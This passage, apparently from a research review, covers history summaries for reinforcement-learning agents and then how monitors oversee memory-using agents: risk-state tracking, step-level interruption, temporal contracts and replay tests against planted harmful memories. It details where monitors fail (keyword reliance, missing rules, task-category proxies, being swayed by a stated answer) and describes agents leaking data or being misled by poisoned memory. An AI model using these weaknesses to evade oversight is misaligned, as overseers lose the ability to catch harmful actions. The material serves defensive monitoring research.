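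For example, suppose the summary in the three-pick task records only whether the robot has made exactly three picks, which is enough to predict the reward. But if the robot is equally likely to have made zero, one or two picks, p gives a one-third chance that the next pick will be the third, while q can be certain whether it will be. The average difference in natural log probability is 0.64, and recording the number of picks removes it.

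This objective does not penalise a summary for keeping too much information. The encoder's limited capacity creates the pressure to discard some. The encoder outputs 50 numbers, scaled to a fixed overall length, and training adds a small amount of noise to each. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this pressure. The noise also makes it impossible to meet the exact conditions of their bisimulation theorem, so the theorem describes an ideal limit.

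The VIBES experiments used six control tasks with background videos, changing body colours and a moving camera. The agents learned from their own runs with four videos and were then tested on four new ones. The table gives average scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Main training signal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | Reward and next summary, with adversary | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | Reward and next summary | 606 ± 27 |
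| HRSSM | Bisimulation distance and partly hidden images | 599 ± 58 |
| CoRe | Matching predicted and real summaries | 586 ± 38 |
| VIBES network, different objective | Reconstructing the image | 417 ± 49 |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstructing the image | 277 ± 10 |
| DBC | Bisimulation distance | 68 ± 12 |

VIBES made its largest gain in a task where an arm must reach a randomly placed target, scoring 930 against 598 for the best earlier method. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods favour what the agent can move, and so neglect the target.

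In a second test, a simulated arm worked in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. For each frame from a cube-lifting task, Freed and colleagues found the five frames with the most similar summaries. Only 8 per cent of these shared the original frame's background, compared with 41 per cent for a DreamerV3 model with three times as many parameters. The two models' scores did not differ significantly, so a summary can retain a good deal of irrelevant detail without obvious harm to the agent's behaviour.

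### Why clutter is a different test

A background video does not help predict the reward, so an encoder with limited capacity loses nothing by dropping it. But if every run has the same pace, the clock rule meets the same objective just as well as the count does. Freed and colleagues did not insert pauses, change the pace or test a trained encoder on another policy's histories. Their results are good evidence of robustness to visual clutter, but they don't establish robustness to history proxies.

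The usual formal definition of a distractor excludes such proxies. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) uses a model that divides the situation into a relevant state and noise, where the noise evolves independently of the agent's actions and never affects the reward. A trace of the robot's last command depends on the robot's actions, so it isn't noise in this sense. The study covers 370 task configurations, but its distractors are random numbers, still images and videos.

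Learning from its own runs does not fully protect an agent either. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes policy confounding, in which an agent's policy creates a spurious correlation. A summary can then be sufficient on the agent's usual paths but fail elsewhere in the same environment. For example, a robot that settles into a steady rhythm fills its training data with runs in which the clock and the count agree. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this from the imitation studies, where the agent plays no part in forming the correlation. As a partial remedy, it examines training on an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

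### Known failures of bisimulation learning

Collapse is most likely when rewards are rare. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that if the reward is always zero, a bisimulation objective maps every state to the same point, because no two states differ in reward, now or later. An untrained robot in the three-pick task could face this problem, because its data contain no reward until it first presses the button after exactly three picks. Until then, the objective does not train the encoder to keep the count that the robot needs to earn a reward.

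*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) found both collapse and the opposite failure, in which the summaries grow out of control. Its remedies include an inverse model like the one above and an extra reward for reaching situations that the agent's model predicts badly. These fixed the problem in its experiments, but the paper gives no principled way to choose how strongly to apply them. An inverse model over full histories would also need protection against the action recorder.

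A newer reply, *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026), replaces differences in observed reward with differences in predicted reward, and proves that this prevents total collapse, where all distances shrink to zero. The proof does not guarantee that the distances separate the right histories, which still depends on the reward predictor.

*Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that bisimulation methods sometimes do much worse than alternatives when trained on fixed recordings, and attributes this largely to missing transitions. The paper changes the training loss to reduce overfitting to incomplete data and rescales the rewards to avoid collapse. Both changes improved two existing algorithms, although neither can supply the missing transitions.

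Many methods also need an accurate model of what happens next. Allen and colleagues note that such models often make restrictive assumptions, such as that outcomes follow a bell curve. If a robot has made two picks and its next attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, the count will be either two or three, but a single bell curve fitted to the count would centre on 2.9. Freed and colleagues avoid estimating bisimulation distances, which they consider the weak point of DBC, but their own model of the next summary also uses a single bell curve.

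Even where these methods work, the distance itself may contribute little. When Luo and colleagues trained encoders using only the distance loss, the loss added little to the encoders' ability to filter noise. On their non-image tasks, much of the best method's success came from predicting its own next summary and normalising its features.

### Choosing a summary by the agent's success

Chittepu and colleagues avoid prediction targets altogether. They keep a language-model agent fixed and search for a short program φ that updates a written summary after each step:

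sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁).

The agent reads its task and this summary instead of the full history. The search maximises J − λT, where J is the agent's success rate and T is the average number of tokens it reads per step. With the chosen λ, cutting T by 100 tokens counts as much as raising J by five percentage points. A summary is acceptable only if the agent keeps at least 90 per cent of its full-history success and reads fewer tokens than with the simple program that starts the search.

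A language model proposes each new program by changing one earlier program or combining two. The agent then attempts training tasks using the summary the program produces. If the program is not acceptable, a second model compares these runs with runs that used the full history and suggests what the summary lacked. The first model can revise the program up to three times. The search took nearly 6,000 runs for ten kinds of task, six in a household simulator and four in a school-science simulator.

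The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, then attempted 254 new tasks. Success in the table is the average of three evaluations.

| Task | Success with full history (per cent) | Success with summary (per cent) | Tokens with full history | Tokens with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 99.3 | 95.7 | 281 | 82 |
| Look at an object in light | 98.2 | 100.0 | 296 | 247 |
| Clean and place | 69.6 | 73.2 | 519 | 245 |
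| Heat and place | 77.8 | 85.2 | 555 | 172 |
| Cool and place | 74.5 | 72.5 | 561 | 167 |
| Place two objects | 92.0 | 88.5 | 430 | 402 |
| Lifespan | 86.1 | 91.7 | 260 | 136 |
| Forces | 63.9 | 69.4 | 394 | 412 |
| Classification | 43.8 | 45.8 | 395 | 169 |
| Genetics | 69.4 | 86.1 | 401 | 247 |

Overall, the agent succeeded in 81.9 per cent of tasks with the summary and 80.2 per cent with the full history, a difference that could be due to chance. With only its most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the summary, it succeeded in 71.9 per cent. Which facts the summary keeps therefore matters, as well as its length. In two kinds of task, one involving placing two objects and the other involving forces, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps.

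The savings were larger in a navigation task of up to 576 steps. The average input fell from 3,967 tokens to 218, with no significant change in success over 50 runs. The program tracked the agent's position from its moves and recorded where it had last seen the target.

As in on-policy training, the agent acts on each candidate summary during the search, so a proxy that fails in ordinary runs lowers the score. Chittepu and colleagues also tried the household summaries, unchanged, with a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B. Its success was 1.5 percentage points lower than with its full history, a difference that could again be due to chance. This tested the summaries under a changed policy, though both models were capable agents doing the same tasks. The researchers did not alter the timing or plant misleading correlates of past actions. The programs discarded ordinary old text from the agent's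 own runs. If the agent's old mistakes had been misleading it, discarding them might have raised success, but there was no clear overall gain.

They did test whether the agent used particular parts of the summary. When they hid the record of which objects were already clean, success in the cleaning task fell from 73 to 4 per cent, because the agent kept cleaning the same object.

Since the summaries come from readable code, a person can also check the code for proxies. The navigation program changes the agent's position only if a forward move was not blocked. The heating program first looks for a message that the object is hot. If it finds neither that message nor a failure, it records the object as hot because the agent gave the command to heat it. If the oven failed and the program did not detect it, the summary would describe a cold object as hot, just as a robot that counts scooping movements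 would count a miss as a spoonful.

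## Monitoring agents whose behaviour depends on history

An agent that starts every task with an empty memory is comparatively easy to check. If its prompt is harmless and its user has authorised the tools it calls, its past gives no further reason for concern. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reasoning does not hold for agents with stored memory, because an old preference, permission or summary can determine the next action. A monitor that checks only the current prompt will therefore miss a fault in an older record.

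Testing becomes harder for the same reason. If an assistant may or may not hold each of 20 notes, it could have any of 2²⁰, or about a million, different memories when it receives a given message, and a test that starts from an empty memory covers only one of them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues sampled different memory states by freezing the memory at intervals and repeating the same messages. Such work is less common than work on building memories. The 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed include more research on storing and retrieving records than on auditing them or undoing their effects.

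A monitor, meaning a person or program that watches the agent and can interrupt it, also needs a history. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent opens customer records, saves extracts in a working file and sends an email through an outside service. Each step is normal for the task, but if the email contains the customers' details, the sequence is a data leak. The same email call would be harmless if the agent had read only a press release. A monitor that checks only the email call can't distinguish the two cases, just as the coffee robot can't see whether a cup contains sugar once the sugar has dissolved.

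### A state for the monitor

The SafetyDrift monitor summarises the run so far in three values: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels), and how reversible its actions are (three levels). Twelve rules assign each of the 60 possible combinations to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

| Step | Most sensitive data | Most powerful tool | Can be undone | Risk level |
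|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Reading | Yes | Safe |
| Open customer records | Sensitive | Reading | Yes | Mild |
| Save extracts | Sensitive | Writing files | Yes | Mild |
| Send email | Sensitive | Network | No | Violated |

The values for data and tools can rise but never fall, so the monitor cannot lose an early step the way a short window does.

Dhodapkar and Pishori then estimated from 285 recorded runs how often agents move from one risk level to another. Let P be the table of these probabilities. The probability of a violation within h steps from level i is the entry for i and "violated" in Pʰ. An agent at the mild level has a 13 per cent chance of a violation at the next step, a 74 per cent chance of staying there and a 13 per cent chance of moving to the elevated level, where the chance of a violation is 7 per cent per step. Its chance of a violation within two steps is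 therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24,

and within five steps it is 46 per cent. The monitor uses a separate table for each of four task categories. From the mild level, the five-step figure is 85 per cent in research and communication tasks, but it is below 5 per cent from any level in system administration and debugging. The monitor raises an alarm when the figure passes a threshold.

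The researchers compared this monitor with a keyword filter and a language model that judged each step, on 38 test runs with a violation and 34 without.

| Monitor | Violations detected (per cent) | Safe runs flagged (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 44.7 | 55.9 |
| Language-model judge, current step only | 52.6 | 38.2 |
| Language-model judge with the last three actions | 57.9 | 47.1 |
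| SafetyDrift, current risk level | 94.7 | 11.8 |
| SafetyDrift, current and previous risk level | 94.7 | 11.8 |

SafetyDrift's alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Giving the judge recent context raised its detection rate slightly but also made it flag more safe runs.

The last two rows concern what a monitor's state must contain. The risk level is not strictly Markovian. A statistical test rejected the Markov property, and adding the previous level raised accuracy in predicting the next one from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent. But the extra information did not change the detection or false-alarm rate. A monitor can work with a state that meets a weaker requirement than bisimulation. The state must distinguish histories that should raise an alarm from those that shouldn't, but it doesn't have to predict everything the agent will do next.

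However, the experiment is a weak test of that idea, because the task category alone could explain most of the result. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every data-handling and communication task, whatever the agent did, would catch 180 of 186 violations (97 per cent) and flag 20 of 171 safe runs (12 per cent). These rates, calculated from the published category totals, are very close to SafetyDrift's own. If the category determines most alarms, adding the previous risk level could hardly change them.

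The experiment also covered only 40 simulated tasks and one main model, Claude Sonnet. The researchers split the data by run rather than by task, so the monitor had probably trained on other runs of its test tasks. Most of the steps were labelled using the same rules the monitor uses, which are based on tools and file types, not content. An email would still count as a leak if the agent had removed all private details before sending it, and a judge that correctly allowed it would be marked wrong.

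For an assistant with stored memory, the monitor's state would also have to include what the memory already holds. If the assistant read a customer's record last week and retrieves its own note about it today, a monitor that starts each task at "none" would underestimate the assistant's exposure.

### When to interrupt

Monitors differ in how much history they read and how often they decide. A step-level monitor decides before each action, though it may read everything that came before. A trajectory-level monitor judges a run as a whole, often after it has ended. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on 4,033 runs from five safety benchmarks. In the table, a monitor misses an unsafe run if it does not intervene by the last step at which the harm was still preventable.

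| Monitor | Level | Unsafe runs missed (per cent) | Safe runs flagged (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | Trajectory | 4.7 | 65.3 |
| AgentDoG | Trajectory | 8.2 | 58.7 |
| StepGuard | Step | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | Step | 27.6 | 20.0 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | Step | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Step | 22.2 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Step | 18.0 | 17.5 |

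The trajectory-level monitors missed little because they flagged most runs of either kind. One intervention at any step counted as flagging the run, which may have disadvantaged monitors designed to give a single verdict.

StepSafe, the researchers' own monitor, can let an action continue, ask for clarification or stop it. Its training data mark the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy and the last step at which stopping still helps. Training rewards the monitor for letting actions continue before the risk is visible, asking while clarification is still useful, and stopping once harm is close.

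They also tested the model on 327 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe run of the same task. A monitor relying on the task category would fail this test. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model judged both runs correctly in 36.4 per cent of pairs and flagged both in 55.0 per cent. After training, it judged both correctly in 75.5 per cent. Nobody has published this test for SafetyDrift, where it would be especially informative.

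*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on when a monitor interrupts an agent. In each of its 1,139 artificial runs, the first sign of danger appears at one turn and the harm becomes irreversible at a later one. In one run, the first sign is a warning that some files are critical, and the harm becomes irreversible with a command to delete them without confirmation. A language model reads the history so far and decides at each turn whether to interrupt. An interruption counts as well timed if it falls between the two points and names the right kind of risk.

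GPT-4o, the best of 16 models, managed this in 40.74 per cent of runs. On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.6 per cent of runs and too late in 0.4 per cent. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. Every run contains a hazard, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a monitor would interrupt a run without one.

Many early stops seemed to be reactions to single words, such as "transfer" or "knife". Sun and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones and counted the early stops that moved into the right interval. There were 115 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 27 for QwQ-32B, although both had stopped early in more than 60 per cent of the original runs. They conclude that QwQ-32B depends more on keywords, but the counts do not establish this, because an early stop that remains after the words are replaced is evidence against dependence on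 those words. The stops that moved did depend on vocabulary, so the monitor itself sometimes relied on a spurious proxy.

### Rules about the order of events

Some requirements are precise enough for a program to check without a language model. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write them as temporal contracts, which are formal rules about sequences of tool calls. "No refund before a policy check" becomes

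(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund,

where ¬ means "not", ∨ "or", U "until" and G "always". The agent must make no refund until it has checked the policy, or make none at all. Their system, ContrAgent, translates each rule into a finite automaton, a device with a limited number of states that changes state as events arrive. This one has to record only whether a check has occurred and whether a refund came first.

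The current state of such an automaton contains all the information about the history needed to apply its rule, because any two histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations. Unless the rule depends on elapsed time, a pause before the check does not affect the result.

Contracts can also cover counts and lasting prohibitions, such as "at most two transfers" or "no changes to the file after the money-laundering check". For such rules, Xiao and colleagues constructed violations in which every call also occurs in a permitted run, so a guard that checks each call separately misses all of them.

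They tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed (per cent) | Forbidden tasks blocked (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 32 |
| Written procedure in the agent's prompt | 64 | 94 |
| Second language model judging each call | 24 | 98 |
| Contracts | 90 | 98 |

The second language model blocked nearly all forbidden tasks but also most permitted ones. The contracts did not have this problem, and they added a median of 0.135 seconds per task, compared with 1.34 for the second model. The test suited the contracts well, because they came from the same written procedures that determined which tasks were permitted.

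A contract can only refer to things that the program can check, such as the name of a tool, an amount or an address. It can require approval before an email goes out, but the program cannot check whether the text indirectly reveals a customer's identity. Duties without a deadline are also hard to check. If the agent must eventually confirm each refund, an unfinished run never breaks the rule because the confirmation may still come, so ContrAgent can tell whether the agent has met this duty only when the session ends.

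Catching a violation also requires that someone has written the relevant rule. On recorded runs from 23 models, the contracts caught between 55 and 100 per cent of violations, depending on the model. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses almost entirely to missing rules, because correcting the most influential reading of events raised overall detection only from 75.1 to 75.4 per cent. False alarms stayed below 1 per cent for 19 of the models.

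### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor that decides at every step has many chances to be wrong about a safe run. If each decision has an independent probability α of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 2 per cent, this is 18 per cent for a run of ten steps, 40 per cent for 25 and 87 per cent for 100. To keep it at 5 per cent over 100 steps, α would have to be about 0.05 per cent. Real errors are not independent, since a monitor may misread the same fact repeatedly, but the risk still grows with the length of the run.

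In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on written reasoning instead of agent runs. Eight language models looked for errors in 237 physics solutions with numbered steps. In the stepwise condition, the monitor read each solution only up to the current step, and a flag at any step flagged the whole solution. The share of error-free solutions that passed ranged from 96.7 per cent with Fable 5 to 17.8 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Although DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged most of the error-free solutions, it located the first error in only 28 per cent of the faulty ones.

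On average, the monitors did slightly worse when they read a solution step by step than when they read it all at once. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faulty and sound solutions judged correctly, was 0.614 for stepwise reading and 0.637 for whole solutions. Yeadon and colleagues caution that the two conditions were not matched for cost or information. In the stepwise condition, the monitors could not see later steps, read the text in pieces and made many more decisions, so the gap does not measure the effect of repeated decisions alone.

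Seeing the conclusion can mislead a monitor. In another experiment, seven of the monitors were told that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. They flagged the same faulty reasoning 66 percentage points less often than monitors given the true answer. A monitor may score well on finished runs partly because it sees the outcome, which is not yet available when it has to decide whether to stop an action.

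SafetyDrift and ContrAgent are less prone to accumulating false alarms because they give the same verdict whenever their state is the same. If an agent makes ten harmless edits to a file, its risk level does not change, so the tenth check is no more likely to raise a false alarm than the first. Their errors come from misclassified events and poorly defined states, and these errors are still more likely to occur in a longer run.

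### Replaying a run with one memory changed

An alarm does not show which memory caused the behaviour, so an overseer can change one memory, rerun the agent from the same point and compare the results. Zhang and An's hidden pauses and the edits to transcripts and databases by Pakhomov and colleagues follow the same logic.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, apply it to stored memories that may misdirect an agent. Their procedure has four steps:

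1. Save the agent's situation just before an action, including the state of its tools and environment.
2. Continue the run with all the retrieved memories as they are.
3. Return to the saved point, neutralise one memory and continue again with the same settings and random seed.
4. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result.

To neutralise a memory, a language model rewrites it to remove the suspected harmful part while keeping the useful facts.

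The comparison yields one measure of action and three of outcome. The action counts as changed if the agent chooses a different tool, gives it different arguments, or changes the required calls, their order or the intended output. The outcome measures record whether the edit prevented a successful attack, prevented a policy violation or allowed a failed task to succeed. They count only these improvements, so a violation that remains after the edit, or that the edit causes, is not evidence against the memory.

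In the severance example, an overseer would rewrite the summary that gave a range for all European staff and replay the reply to employee C. If the promise of £20,000 disappeared, the overseer would know that the summary had contributed to it. Searching the memory for suspicious wording would probably miss the summary because it looks like an ordinary business note.

Direct replay takes a lot of computation. With four retrieved memories and three repeats, each decision needs 3 × (1 + 4) = 15 continuations, so a run with ten decisions needs 150. Pan and colleagues therefore replay runs only in advance, and train a smaller model on the results to predict the four measures before the agent acts. Running this model and rewriting suspect memories added 1.52 seconds per task, while direct replay was about 20 times slower. In one benchmark with planted harmful memories, the defence reduced successful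 attacks from 47 to 5 per cent and raised task success from 48 to 77 per cent.

The predictions still produce many false alarms, because few memories are harmful. In the hardest detection test, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4 per cent of retrieved memories were harmful. At a setting that flagged 10 per cent of the harmless memories, the predictive model caught 55 per cent of the harmful ones, so only about one flagged memory in five would be harmful. That is tolerable if the response is to rewrite the memory carefully, but not if it is to delete the memory or stop the task.

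Replay also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. A simulator or a copied database allows this, but a sent email cannot be unsent, and an outside service may respond differently the second time. Lee and colleagues found that an agent can behave differently when it runs again even if nothing has changed. Three repeats reduce this noise but cannot remove it. An overseer could measure the noise by also replaying the run with a harmless memory reworded.

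Changing one memory at a time can give the wrong answer when memories interact. If two notes contain the same outdated address, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither seems to matter. If two notes do harm only in combination, removing either one prevents the harm, so each appears responsible. Testing every combination takes 16 versions for four memories and about a million for 20. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their single edits miss such interactions.

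The edited history may also be one the agent could never have produced. If the agent has already quoted a note in its transcript, removing the note leaves a reference to missing text, and any change in behaviour may be a response to that mismatch. Pan and colleagues discard replays in which the edit damaged harmless content or altered other inputs, but this check does not cover earlier actions that depended on the memory. Starting the replay before the agent first retrieved the note would avoid the mismatch but would require repeating more of the run.
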